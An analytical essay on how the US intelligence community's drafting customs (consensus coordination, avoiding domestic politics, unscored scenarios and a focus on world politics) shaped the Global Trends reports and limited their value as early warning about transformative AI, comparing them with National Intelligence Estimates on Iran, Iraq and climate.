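# How Institutional Norms Limit US Intelligence Agencies' Long-Range Foresight about Technology

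## How US intelligence agencies write about the distant future

Global Trends is a series of public reports in which US intelligence analysts describe what the world may look like fifteen to twenty years ahead. The first edition appeared in 1997 and the seventh, on the world of 2040, in March 2021. The series looks weak as early warning of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economies, societies or military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. One explanation is that the analysts follow four norms: they draft by consensus, do not assess US domestic politics, give no probabilities for their scenarios, and treat world politics as the main cause of change. The fault may instead lie with readers who do not act on the reports, or with the politicians who control the agencies. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing who writes the reports, under what rules, and for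 whom.

### The institutions

The intelligence community consists of 18 government bodies that collect and analyse intelligence, including the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. A Director of National Intelligence coordinates them. Jay Clayton took that post in August 2026 (Reuters, *Jay Clayton Sworn in as U.S. Director of National Intelligence*, 2026). The Director's staff is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Congress created it in the years after the attacks of September 2001 because investigators had found that the CIA, the FBI and other agencies failed to share what they knew about al-Qaeda's plots (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged*, 2026). ODNI had about 2,000 employees in January 2025. By July 2026 it had little more than half that number, according to congressional aides (The Philadelphia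 Inquirer, *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*, 2026).

The National Intelligence Council (NIC), part of ODNI, writes the intelligence community's joint analysis and its long-range analysis. It grew out of the CIA's Office of National Estimates and the ideas of Sherman Kent, an early CIA analyst. Kent thought that intelligence officers should stand behind decision-makers "with the book opened at the right page" and, if asked, analyse courses of action "without indicating choice". In *Estimating the estimators*, a 2026 essay on the NIC's uncertain future, Tom Griffin traces the council's present ethos to that idea.

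The National Intelligence Council (NIC) exists by statute, under a provision of the U.S. Code that dates from 2004. The Director of National Intelligence appoints its members, who are senior analysts from the agencies and outside experts, and can dismiss them at any time. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director, dismissed the chair and vice chair after the NIC concluded that Venezuela's government was most likely not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. That finding contradicted President Trump's rationale for deporting alleged gang members without due process. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by June 2026 about 20 of the council's staff had left or lost their posts, including senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia, China and Europe.

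The council's national intelligence officers each cover a region or a subject and lead the joint assessments. Under ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* (2008), the directive on the council's duties, they also write personal assessments, without the other agencies' agreement, for the President's Daily Briefing and for senior policymakers. An officer who foresaw something the agencies would not endorse therefore had a way to tell the White House.

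The Strategic Futures Group, part of the NIC, produced Global Trends. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on its 2025 reorganisation says the group was meant to be the NIC's "strategic and long-range forecasting arm" and that its main role was to produce a Global Trends report every four years. The fact sheet also announces that the group is being abolished, which Axios reported on 20 August 2025 in *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*.

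### Estimates and Global Trends

The NIC's flagship product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgment on one question of national security. According to *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, one or more analysts write a draft, the agencies coordinate it (they review it and agree on its wording, or record dissent), and the agency heads and the Director then formally consider it. An estimate can be so specific that later evidence could show it to be wrong. In the 2007 estimate on Iran, for example, the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003.

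According to the foreword to the 2021 edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, the Strategic Futures Group began with "structural forces" in four areas: demographics, environment, economics and technology. It then examined how those forces would play out among individuals and societies, among states, and in the international system. Finally, it identified several key uncertainties and used them to build five scenarios for 2040. Each scenario describes a possible future and is meant to prompt thought, not to predict.

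| | National Intelligence Estimate | Global Trends |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A judgment on one question | An "analytic framework" for national security strategy |
| Readers | The President, senior policymakers, the two congressional intelligence committees | Policymakers early in each administration, and the public around the world |
| Time span | No fixed span; usually the foreseeable future | About two decades |
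| Authority | The official position of the Director, with any dissents | The NIC's own perspective, and neither the community's coordinated view nor US policy |

Most public intelligence writing has a much shorter time horizon. For example, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with the next year.

An estimate can also cover the long run, but the Congressional Research Service doubted that this was a good use of the form. It noted that an estimate on a subject such as China's evolution over twenty years might be no more accurate or perceptive than the work of leading academics, and that some observers complained that such estimates escape the scrutiny scholars give one another. Estimates are at their best when the agencies have secret information, which nobody has about 2040, so Global Trends draws on outside help. The 2021 edition drew on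 conversations with academics, business leaders in Asia, civil society groups in Africa and high school students in Washington.

Official standing does not guarantee influence either. In 2004 a group of senior intelligence officials reviewed the agencies' work on Iraq and concluded that estimates, which have that standing, had with few exceptions "not carried great weight in policy deliberations". Customers had often used them to promote their own agendas. A lack of official standing may therefore not explain why Global Trends failed as a warning.

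### The nine analytic standards

The Director steers the agencies mainly through numbered Intelligence Community Directives, of which the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* keeps a public list. Number 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the rules for analysis across the whole community. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of tradecraft, under which analysts should:

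1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain uncertainty, including how likely an event is and how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgment;
3. keep the underlying information apart from their own assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. show why the matter is relevant to the customer and what it implies;
6. argue clearly and logically;
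7. explain how a judgment has changed, or not, since earlier analysis;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual material where it helps.

The second standard includes a table that ties each likelihood term to a range of percentages. Two other standards bear directly on long-range work. Under the fourth, considering alternatives is particularly important when analysts forecast future trends or when "low probability events could produce high-impact results". Under the eighth, analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". Someone who knew the agencies only from this directive would expect their long-range reports to contain fairly bold judgments with odds attached.

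### The four norms

Congress enacted none of the four norms in the NIC's statute, and consensus drafting fits poorly with the statute's requirement that estimates include "alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community". Consensus drafting is a custom that grew up around a 2008 ODNI directive, which has the NIC produce "coordinated assessments" of the community's views. Coordination encourages wording that every agency can sign. The custom keeps readers from mistaking one agency's opinion for the whole community's, and it makes analysts who disagree confront each other's evidence. The usual complaint is that it makes estimates vague. John McLaughlin, who oversaw the estimate process as deputy director of central intelligence, told the 9/11 Commission's staff that negotiation weakened judgments, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is less clear whether this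 affected Global Trends, because the 2021 edition includes an explicit disclaimer that it is not the community's coordinated view. However, the NIC sought feedback inside and outside government before finishing it, and informal review can also weaken a text.

The agencies' silence on US domestic politics is also a custom, though officials describe it as part of the job. The plainest statement of it is in the scope note to the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election, which ODNI released together with its *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017). According to the note, the intelligence community "does not analyze US political processes or US public opinion", so the CIA, FBI and NSA did not assess whether Russia's campaign had affected the result. Neither the NIC's statute nor the analytic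 standards contains such a ban. The Congressional Research Service likewise wrote that detailed treatment of US plans has "traditionally" lain outside the agencies' remit. The custom protects citizens from having spy agencies study how they vote, and it protects the agencies from accusations of taking sides. It causes problems when the outcome depends on what Americans do. In late 1990 intelligence assessments suggested that a war with Iraq would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against authorising it largely for that reason, and the ground war was over in days. A former staff member complained that the Senate's intelligence committee never received "blue team" information, which covers US forces, and had not heard that stealth aircraft would take part. Although stealth aircraft are not a matter of domestic politics, the same habit of looking only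 abroad kept them out of the analysis. That habit is awkward for forecasting AI, since many of the leading developers are American companies.

The Strategic Futures Group chose to leave probabilities out of its scenarios, though no rule required it to. ODNI's standards, if anything, favor including them, since they list likelihood among the factors to address when an analyst discusses alternatives. The group's stated reason was that scenarios exist "to widen the aperture as to the possibilities". This has some merit, because a busy reader who sees a number on each of five futures will turn to the most likely and skip the rest, and a percentage for the world of 2040 may look like knowledge that nobody has. But without numbers, a reader cannot tell a future that the group takes seriously from one that it included for variety. The norm applies only to scenarios, and in ordinary assessments the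 agencies routinely use words such as "likely" and "unlikely".

Treating world politics as the main driver is the norm that is hardest to document. It too is a choice of method, perhaps reinforced by professional habit, and the 2021 foreword gives only partial evidence for it. The foreword presents technology as one of four foundational forces, on a level with demographics. World politics enters when the book moves from those forces to "how populations and leaders will act on and respond to" them, so that technology sets the conditions in which people and governments act. The NIC also chose the four areas partly because the data allowed projections "with a reasonable degree of confidence", a criterion that suits birth rates very well but suits a technology badly if the main worry is that it will depart from its own past trend. The approach keeps the work relevant to the people who make foreign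 and defence policy, for whom the fifth analytic standard obliges analysts to write. The NIC did not necessarily lack access to technical expertise, since the 2008 directive put a Scientific and Technical Intelligence Committee under its supervision.

People who defend the norms usually appeal to Kent's ideal of the analyst who informs policy but stays out of making it. Gregory Treverton, a former NIC chairman, wrote in June 2026 that the chair had known the politics of only a few close colleagues on the council's staff, and that the staff worried constantly about "politicizing", or shaping an assessment to suit a policymaker. Paul Wolfowitz, who later helped to run the Pentagon during the Iraq war, took the opposite view in 1995, arguing that analysts' claim to special standing was too often "a dodge" that let them conceal their own ignorance or bias. Griffin, who quotes both, accepts that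 the tension is real but points to Iraq, where policy prevailed over independent analysis, with bad results. Iraq is a good example, but it doesn't settle Wolfowitz's complaint, because a rule that protects sound analysis from political interference also shields poor analysis from policymakers' questions. One has to look at particular reports to see which the rule did.

### A yardstick for warning

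Strategic warning means notice of a major danger early enough for leaders to change policy. The 2008 directive made providing it one of the NIC's duties but did not define the term. It also gave the council a Long-Range Analysis Unit to work on "under-examined strategic threats", so the council's job included distant dangers.

A useful warning meets four conditions:

- it names the event;
- it gives some idea of how likely the event is, or how soon it may come;
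- it lists signs to watch for;
- it reaches someone able to act.

All four have a basis in the agencies' own rules. Under ODNI's eighth standard, analysts should address "the likelihood, timing, and nature of the outcome". The second, third and fourth standards call for indicators, which are observable signs that would change a judgment. The general rule on timeliness requires analysis to arrive while customers can still act on it.

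The invented forecast "Artificial intelligence will be increasingly important by 2040" meets none of the first three conditions, since almost anything that happened would fit it. An invented forecast that meets all three is "There is a one in five chance that by 2035 AI systems will do most of the work of AI research, and the first sign will be laboratories that stop hiring junior researchers." It may well be false, but an official could plan around it, and an analyst could check it every year.

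The yardstick measures whether a warning is usable, not whether it is true. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the agencies wrote that Baghdad, "if left unchecked", would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They named an event, a likelihood and a period, and delivered the document to Congress four weeks after starting it. But significant parts were wrong, and the agencies had failed to flag how uncertain their evidence was.

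The fourth condition depends least on the authors. In a report that the press revealed in March 2026, the NIC judged that even a large-scale American assault would be unlikely to oust Iran's military and clerical establishment. Griffin notes that the administration declined to say whether President Trump was briefed on the report before ordering the attack. If he was not, the report failed as a warning for a reason unrelated to consensus, scenarios or any other drafting norm.

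The National Intelligence Council (NIC) never claimed that Global Trends provided warning in this sense. "The goal is not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040", it wrote in 2021, and ODNI's *Mission Integration* page describes the whole series in nearly the same words. The reports are still worth judging as warning, because the NIC also hoped to help policymakers "prepare for an array of possible futures", and it is hard to prepare for a danger that nobody has named. But a low score shows only that the series did not work as a warning system, not that the NIC did its own job badly. It also does not show what the agencies told the government in private, because most of the NIC's work is classified, according to ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* page.

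## Consensus drafting: two 2021 reports on the world of 2040

In 2021 the National Intelligence Council (NIC) published two reports that look as far ahead as 2040. *Global Trends 2040* is dated March but came out in April. *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (NIC, 2021), a National Intelligence Estimate, followed in October. All 18 intelligence agencies coordinated the estimate, and ODNI (2021) called its findings their "consensus view" when announcing it. The NIC issued *Global Trends 2040* as its own perspective, without the agencies' formal agreement.

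The same council produced both reports within seven months, so they offer about the best comparison in the public record of drafting with and without coordination. But some of the differences between the texts must come from their origins and scope. The President had ordered the estimate, which covered one subject with a huge scientific literature, while Global Trends ranged from birth rates to world order.

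### How the agencies coordinate an estimate

The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), the estimate on Tehran's nuclear programme, begins with an official account of the process. It usually takes several months at least, and comes to roughly five steps:

1. The national intelligence officer for the subject writes terms of reference, a paper that sets the questions, assigns the drafting and fixes a timetable. The agencies comment on it. Paul Pillar, a former officer for the Near East, told UPI (2006) that on quieter topics this meant asking "is this OK?", while on controversial ones the agency heads might get involved.
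2. One or more analysts write a draft, and the NIC's other officers criticise it before the agencies see it.
3. Representatives of the agencies meet and go through the whole text line by line. They also give each key judgment a level of confidence.
4. The agency heads, sitting as the National Intelligence Board with the Director in the chair, review the text and approve it.
5. An agency that still disagrees has its view printed in the text or in a footnote.

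A level of confidence describes the evidence and not the odds, so the agencies can have high confidence that something is unlikely.

The Iran estimate includes two examples of recorded disagreement. The agencies judged that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. In the next sentence, the State Department's intelligence bureau said it thought this unlikely before 2013. The Energy Department and the NIC also stated that they had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its entire weapons programme. Each note is a line or two long and would matter to an official deciding how fast to act.

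In *Change and Continuity*, an account of his five years as NIC chairman, Christopher Kojm (2015) denies that the process meant "watering down" judgments. He tried to settle most disputes before the board met, leaving the agency heads only one or two points to argue about. But he also carried in his pocket the passage of the 2004 intelligence reform law that requires differences to be "fully considered and brought to the attention of policymakers", and he twice cancelled a board meeting because the agencies disagreed too much. Kojm is not a neutral witness to his own record, but the cancellations do suggest that he didn't force agreement. They also delayed the estimates on which the agencies disagreed most.

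Sherman Kent (1975), who oversaw the writing of estimates for much of the 1950s and 1960s, was franker about what drafts lost in coordination. He thought it almost inevitable that some crisp sentences would become less precise, because the chairman kept accommodating people whose views lay close to the draft. When disagreements were large, the chairman's job was to isolate them and make the objector write a dissent. Kent thought that without the right to dissent, controversial estimates would have turned into "meaningless platitudes". If he was right, coordination is more likely to obscure small disagreements than large ones.

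That protection has two gaps. An agency can dissent only from answers to the questions asked, so it cannot use a dissent to raise a topic that the terms of reference leave out. And only agencies can dissent, so an analyst whose superiors disagree with her cannot record her view in a footnote.

### How the NIC drafted Global Trends 2040

According to the foreword, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) reviewed earlier editions for lessons, consulted widely, commissioned research, wrote a draft, and revised it after "internal and external feedback". No board of agency heads had to approve the result. In Kojm's time, the chairman or a vice chairman could release any NIC product except an estimate on their own authority.

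The agencies still took part, however. The National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements* thanks officers from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the State, Defense, Energy and Treasury departments and other bodies, who variously attended workshops, reviewed drafts and wrote specific content. As far as the public record shows, none had a veto. But Kojm makes clear that the NIC depends on the agencies, above all the CIA, to lend it analysts for its other work, so it has reason to take a CIA reviewer's objection seriously.

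The outside consultation was just as broad. The authors name 26 scholars and other experts who commented on early drafts and outlines. One is John McLaughlin, presumably the former deputy director who had complained about what negotiation does to estimates. Another is Jason Matheny, the founding director of a Georgetown University centre that studies AI and national security. So the NIC showed its plans to at least one person who knew the subject well, though his advice is not public. Another 34 scholars, most of them specialists in international relations, took part in workshops or gave feedback over three years. Consultation on this scale brings in ideas that a closed group would miss, but it probably also pulls a text towards what most of those consulted find plausible.

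Official authors also hesitate to publish anything that might embarrass Washington when foreign governments can read it. Mathew Burrows (2021), the principal author of three earlier editions of Global Trends, recalled in *Reading between the lines of the US intelligence community’s latest reports* that "multipolarity" and the "relative decline" of the United States were taboo until he and his colleagues "snuck them into" the 2008 edition. He does not say who enforced the taboo. His account shows that Global Trends writers felt pressure even though the report was not an estimate, but that they could get around it. That would have been much harder in a meeting where 18 agencies checked every line.

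### What each text tells the reader

The climate estimate largely avoids the vagueness that critics usually blame on consensus drafting. The National Intelligence Council and the agencies judged that countries were collectively "unlikely to meet the Paris goals", the limits on warming agreed in 2015. They wrote that some governments were using a climate pledge "to mask a lack of seriousness", and they named 11 countries of great concern. An official could disagree with any of these statements, and later events could show some of them to be wrong.

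The agencies also separated what they knew well from what they did not. They adopted the federal scientists' high confidence in projections of global temperature and moderate confidence in regional ones. They had moderate confidence in their own judgments about how fast countries would cut emissions. They had "low to moderate" confidence in their judgments about how the effects of climate change might cascade into threats to US security, the main thing the President had asked about.

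Global Trends 2040 grades certainty less finely. It also uses words such as "likely", but in the foreword the National Intelligence Council grades certainty by section of the book. The Council is more confident about the four structural forces, including technology, than about how people and states will respond. This gives readers little help in judging how sure the Council was about a particular sentence on AI.

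Neither report records a dissenting agency. The lack of recorded dissent is informative only for the estimate, because every agency had a formal opportunity to object to it, whereas Global Trends had no procedure for objections.

Unanimity can easily make the details of an estimate seem more certain than they are. In the Harvard Gazette's *How climate change will impact national security* (2021), the intelligence historian Calder Walton stressed that 18 agencies had jointly found climate change to be a threat: "There are no naysayers; there's no doubt." He was right about the estimate on that basic point, but the agencies had fairly little confidence in the details, even though they agreed on those too.

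The intelligence agencies took the "broad consensus" of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US National Climate Assessment and federal science agencies as the estimate's baseline, and the federal science agencies then reviewed its scientific content. The scope note set aside "small minority scientific perspectives", from the view that climate change is "nonexistent" to the view that it is "a near-term existential threat to humanity". This is reasonable as a summary of the evidence but lopsided as a warning, because governments would waste only some money on preparation if the sceptics were right, while the loss could be almost total if the most alarmed scientists were right. An agency could hardly use its right to dissent to repair this, because the scope note excluded the minority views before the agencies had made any judgments. The same rule would also be difficult to apply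 to AI, which in 2021 had no body like the climate panel to say what the consensus was.

The agencies address some extreme outcomes in an annex on four developments that would change their assessment. Two of these are unexpectedly fast melting of the ice sheets and the near-term collapse of a major Atlantic current, which could alter North Atlantic air temperatures by more than 7°C. The agencies give no odds for either. In another annex, written under his own title, an Energy Department official states that scientists cannot yet adequately predict when part of the climate system will pass a tipping point. A third annex reports the argument that economic models understate the risks, "possibly greatly".

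All of this is on the record, but where a busy reader may miss it. Kojm regarded the key judgments, about three pages long, as the only part of an estimate that all senior policymakers are likely to read. Just Security's *Getting climate intelligence right* similarly complained that the "massive" effects on the United States appear in the last paragraph of the main text. The assessment's scope explains that placement better than bargaining among agencies does, because its authors had excluded effects on US territory from the start.

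The two reports also treat climate catastrophe in oddly similar ways. In the estimate's annex, a global climate disaster matters because it "mobilizes massive collective action", which would overturn the judgment that countries will keep arguing about who should act. In one of the five scenarios in Global Trends 2040, a climate catastrophe likewise leads to a rebirth of cooperation, and Burrows complained that the report used the disaster as "a prop". Both reports focus more on what a catastrophe would do to diplomacy than on the catastrophe itself. Coordination can't be the cause, because the NIC formally coordinated only one of them.

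### One agency at 40 percent

The effect of a minority view on a combined estimate depends on how the opinions are combined. Suppose that 17 agencies put the chance of some disaster in the next ten years at 5 percent, and one puts it at 40 percent. The mean is (17 × 5 + 40) / 18, or about 7 percent.

| What the report prints | What the reader learns | What the reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The median: 5 percent | The typical agency's view | That anyone disagrees |
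| The mean: about 7 percent | A figure slightly above the typical view | That no agency believes 7 percent |
| An agreed phrase: "we cannot rule out" | The disaster is possible and serious | Whether the chance is nearer 5 percent or 40 |
| A recorded dissent: "5 percent, but one agency judges 40 percent", with its reasons | Both views and the size of the gap | Which agency is right |

The phrase in the third row, "we cannot rule out," is real. In the Iran estimate, the National Intelligence Council explained that it referred to an unlikely or remote event with consequences serious enough to mention. Since both 5 and 40 percent are below even odds, all 18 agencies could honestly agree to it. ODNI's 2015 analytic standards tie likelihood words to narrower ranges, which makes it harder, but not impossible, to cover such different estimates with one phrase. In the climate estimate, the agencies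 wrote of "a growing risk" that some country would try to cool the planet on its own by reflecting sunlight, but that phrase doesn't indicate how large the risk is.

Suppose that preparing for the disaster costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion if it came. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of disaster exceeds 10 percent. An official who goes by the median or mean estimate would do nothing. An official who sees the dissent can also consider the chance, w, that the lone agency has the better estimate. The overall probability of disaster is then 5 + 35w percent, so the official should prepare if w is more than one in seven, even if they think the dissenter is probably wrong.

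The mean, by contrast, always gives a dissenting agency a weight of one in eighteen, whether that agency employs the only people who have studied the question or has predicted the same disaster every year since 1990.

But dissents take time to read, and they help only readers who know something about the dissenter. The example also assumes that a whole agency holds the minority view. If instead a tenth of the analysts in each of the 18 agencies hold it, every agency may well bring an estimate of 5 percent to the meeting, and there will be no dissent to record. In 2021, that was probably the more realistic case for the view that transformative AI might arrive well before 2040.

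### The case for consensus and the case against

Kent defended coordination mostly as a way to catch errors. He had often seen a representative's far-fetched argument collapse when people from other agencies examined the evidence, and he counted this "elimination of absurdities" among the major benefits of the process. Kojm gives a milder example, in which the NIC's economics officer reviewed colleagues' drafts on Russia and Egypt and greatly improved them by adding the perspective of investors.

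Coordination also keeps one office's enthusiasm from becoming the government's view. In the late 1950s, Kent recalled, the US Air Force dissented from estimates that the Soviet Union would add only modestly to its heavy bombers. The Air Force, which wanted many more bombers of its own at the time, expected a very large increase. The Soviet Union never built that fleet. Had the Air Force been writing alone, the President would have read its forecast as the main text instead of as a dissent. Coordination would also hold back a lone agency with an early and correct warning about AI, and nobody can design a procedure that stops only the mistaken forecasts.

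*National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo for Congress by Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, sets out critics' three complaints about coordination. It can lead to gridlock, to "lowest common denominator" language, and to groupthink, in which people discourage opposing views without realising it. Printing dissents is a decent remedy for weak language but does much less about groupthink, because people who all share an assumption have no reason to dissent from it.

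The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons had both problems. According to the Congressional Research Service, the finding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme rested largely on aluminium tubes that most agencies thought were meant for enriching uranium. The minority who disagreed about the tubes were right. Every agency agreed on the broader judgement that Iraq was determined to rebuild its weapons programmes. The Senate's intelligence committee later found groupthink so pervasive that the agencies had not used their own procedures for challenging assumptions.

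Much less of this debate applies to Global Trends 2040. It got some of the benefit of error checking from reviewers inside and outside government, but the NIC's disclaimer gave up the authority of a joint judgment. The 18 agencies did not bargain over the wording, so formal coordination cannot explain what was left out. In April 2021, Burrows asked why the report had no scenario on whether AI would empower or disempower human beings, which the NIC was free to include. Informal pressure may have played a part, as it did with American decline, but no one involved has publicly described a reviewer removing a bolder passage on AI.

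Later remarks by the report's lead author, Maria Langan-Riekhof, suggest a simpler explanation, that the authors got the forecast wrong themselves rather than being talked out of a better one. In Ipsos' *Why considering the worst case needs to be part of your planning*, an interview given a couple of years after publication, she said that AI language models "arrived faster than we thought they would". In the same answer, she mentioned that India had overtaken China in population before the report's date of 2027. The interview is weak evidence, because officials seldom discuss internal disagreements in public.

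More coordination might even have helped. If one of the 18 agencies had taken transformative AI seriously in 2021, an estimate on the subject would have given it the right to put its number and reasons in front of the President. With Global Trends, it could only have tried to persuade the report's writers.

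## The 2012 Global Trends report: a review of past editions and a chapter on the United States

In December 2012 the NIC published *Global Trends 2030*, with a chapter on the future role of the United States. It included the subject partly because outside reviewers had found that earlier editions assumed America's central place in the world. The NIC keeps out of US domestic politics, so it had to decide how much of the country's future it could discuss.

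### What the reviewers found

Before starting on the new edition, the NIC commissioned an academic study of the previous four and held a conference on how to correct their weaknesses. The National Intelligence Council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, a summary on the project's blog, lists six things the reviewers wanted:

1. **More on the role of the United States.** Earlier editions had assumed that the country was central, and readers were left to wonder how other powers would respond if it declined or decisively reasserted itself.
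2. **A clearer account of who matters.** The NIC had described the gradual rise of nonstate actors without making clear how it saw their role compared with that of states.
3. **A better grasp of speed.** The NIC had the directions right ("China up, Russia down"), but China's power kept growing faster than it expected. The reviewers saw a general tendency to underestimate rates of change.
4. **More on crises and sudden breaks.** The word "trends" in the titles suggests continuity, though the 2008 edition had come close to abandoning that view.
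5. **More attention to ideology.** The reviewers admitted that ideology is hard to define or measure. They had in mind smaller shifts in belief that drive behaviour, and not only grand systems such as communism.
6. **More on second- and third-order consequences.** They suggested war games or simulations to explore how governments might act at a tipping point.

The role of the United States matters partly because the country affects nearly every other subject in the series, from alliances to trade. If analysts fix that role in advance, their other projections depend on an unstated assumption.

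The finding about speed probably matters more for AI, because small errors in a growth rate compound. An analyst who expects something to grow by 7 percent a year will predict that it nearly quadruples in twenty years, but at 10 percent it grows almost sevenfold. The reviewers' example was China, which the agencies were free to study, so a ban on domestic subjects can't explain why the NIC's forecasts of change there were too slow. About a decade after the reviewers pointed out this kind of error, Maria Langan-Riekhof described another case of it when she said that language models had arrived faster than her team expected.

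The NIC left readers to judge how well the 2012 edition addressed these criticisms. The NIC also wrote the summary, which may be less critical than the study.

### The chapter on the American role

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* names the US role as one of six "game-changers", uncertain factors that could send the world in different directions. The other five are the global economy, governance, the potential for conflict, regional instability and new technologies. The report adds that readers, particularly overseas, had criticised earlier editions for not discussing America's impact at greater length.

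The National Intelligence Council (NIC) had posted a draft of the chapter's opening in May 2012. In it, the NIC called the evolution of the United States over the next 15 to 20 years "a big uncertainty" and one of the most important variables for the international order. It considered relative economic decline inevitable, but thought the country would most likely still be first among equals in 2030. The NIC wrote that an economically restored America would help the world deal with its major problems, while a "weak and defensive" one would make a dysfunctional international system more likely.

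This was a substantive answer to the reviewers, since it turned a fixed assumption into a variable. But the chapter is mostly about relative power, the economy and energy, and it leaves out parties, elections, regulation and particular policies. The reader learns that whether the American economy recovers matters a great deal, but learns very little about which decisions in Washington would help or hinder recovery. In 2011 a standoff in Congress over the federal debt limit had led the ratings agency Standard & Poor's to downgrade US government debt. An NIC analyst writing about the prospects of France or Brazil would have treated such a standoff as central.

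In the draft, the NIC called an economically restored United States "the likeliest scenario", but it cut those words from the published opening, removing a judgment of likelihood on the question that the chapter treats as most important. The NIC gave no public reason. An editor may have wanted a shorter sentence, the authors may have become less sure, or someone may have disliked the idea of intelligence officers giving odds on the nation's recovery in an election year.

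### Three rules about domestic matters

People often speak as if one rule kept US intelligence analysts away from American affairs. There are really three, and they have different foundations.

Analysts do not recommend policy. Joshua Huminski, reviewing the 2021 edition in the Diplomatic Courier, wrote that the intelligence community is "proscribed from offering recommendations on policy", and he considered the absence of suggestions the report's "greatest strength". "Proscribed" slightly overstates the law. Statute requires national intelligence to be independent of political considerations, and ODNI's analytic standards forbid analysts to shape their work to advocate a policy, but neither text explicitly bans advice. The rest of the prohibition is a custom that goes back to Sherman Kent.

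Analysts also do not assess domestic politics, as the agencies stated in the 2017 scope note on Russian interference. The most relevant legal limits mostly cover agencies' activities rather than their writing. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and internal security functions. President Reagan's 1981 Executive Order 12333 restricts how the agencies collect information about Americans, though it lets them use public sources. A paragraph based on newspaper reports about how a midterm election might change American climate policy would seem to violate neither. The ban on writing such a paragraph is a custom that developed around the legal limits.

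Finally, analysts do not usually do net assessment, which means weighing US strengths and policies against those of rivals. This custom kept stealth aircraft out of the assessments before the 1991 Gulf War. It mainly reflects a division of labour. Intelligence officers know foreign forces, while the Defense Department knows American forces and plans, and from 1973 the Pentagon had an Office of Net Assessment to combine the two.

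| Rule | Basis | An invented sentence about AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| No policy recommendations | Custom, supported by the analytic standards and by the statutory demand for independence | "Congress should license the largest AI training runs." |
| No assessment of domestic politics | Custom, next to legal limits on policing and on collecting information about Americans | "Congress will probably not license them, because the industry's allies control the key committees." |
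| No weighing of the United States against rivals | Custom and division of labour | "American laboratories are a year ahead of China's, and export controls will preserve that lead." |

The 2012 chapter compared American power with China's, which was an open departure from the custom against net assessment. It left out politicians, in keeping with the ban on domestic politics. The NIC could therefore relax one of these rules when it saw a reason to, apparently without anyone stopping it.

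### What outsiders could write

Private organisations are free of all three rules. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held a conference on the 2030 report at which Burrows, the report's principal author, discussed the future of the United States as a determining factor for the rest of the world. The Atlantic Council's *Global Trends 2030*, an account of his panel, refers readers to the think tank's own report, *Envisioning 2030: US Strategy for a Post-Western World*, which recommends how to respond to the world the NIC described.

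Burrows later joined the Atlantic Council and wrote about the subjects he had avoided in government. The first part of his report, *Global risks 2035* (Burrows, 2016), is titled "Unraveling at home". He wrote that populism looked likely to last and would make it harder to deal with ageing populations and debt. He warned that the world could split into hostile blocs faster if the United States put high tariffs on Chinese goods, broke with its European and NATO partners and quarrelled with its neighbours over immigration. He also gave the next president a checklist for the first 100 days, including entitlement reform, easier immigration for skilled workers and more vocational training. The report came out less than seven weeks before the 2016 presidential election, and an NIC officer could hardly have published any of these views or recommendations.

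This freedom was useful because it let Burrows name specific American decisions and their likely effects in his warning about tariffs. The United States imposed large tariffs on Chinese goods starting in 2018. Burrows was wrong about other things. For example, his base case had Britain keeping its access to the European single market, but Britain left the market.

Burrows added less on AI. He did write that robotics and AI could upend skilled as well as unskilled work, with "few big winners and many more losers" in the short term. But his checklist's examples of new technologies that might become threats to national security were geoengineering, drones, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. This is only one list by one author, but he knew the series as well as anyone and no longer had to follow its rules. His omission of AI therefore makes explanations based on those rules look weaker. The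 ban on domestic subjects was probably not what kept a stronger warning about AI out of the editions he wrote.

### The Senate's bill for 2027

Section 308 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would write some of these limits into law by establishing that the Director of National Intelligence has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and no internal security functions. The CIA has been under a similar limit since 1947. Because the section deals with powers, it would have little effect on a long-range report.

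Section 609 could affect such a report a good deal. Under the National Security Act, "intelligence" now "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The bill would change "includes" to "means", which would turn an open list into a complete definition. It would also narrow the definition of "national intelligence", the kind the NIC writes. The present definition extends to any matter bearing on national or homeland security, while the new one would cover only "foreign threats to the United States, its people, property, or interests".

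It would then be unclear whether the law allows a chapter on America's own future or an estimate of the risk of a serious accident at an American AI laboratory. However, the section only defines terms and sets no penalty for analysis that falls outside them. Much would depend on how cautiously the Director's lawyers read it.

Section 603 would also turn the analytic standards into law, including the ban on shaping analysis to advocate a "policy viewpoint", which would give the rule against recommendations a firmer basis. Section 604 would stop ODNI from using its management account to support analytic work by think tanks, such as the Atlantic Council, that take money from governments outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The bill would therefore narrow what the agencies may study and make it harder for them to pay some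 of the outsiders who study the topics they may not.

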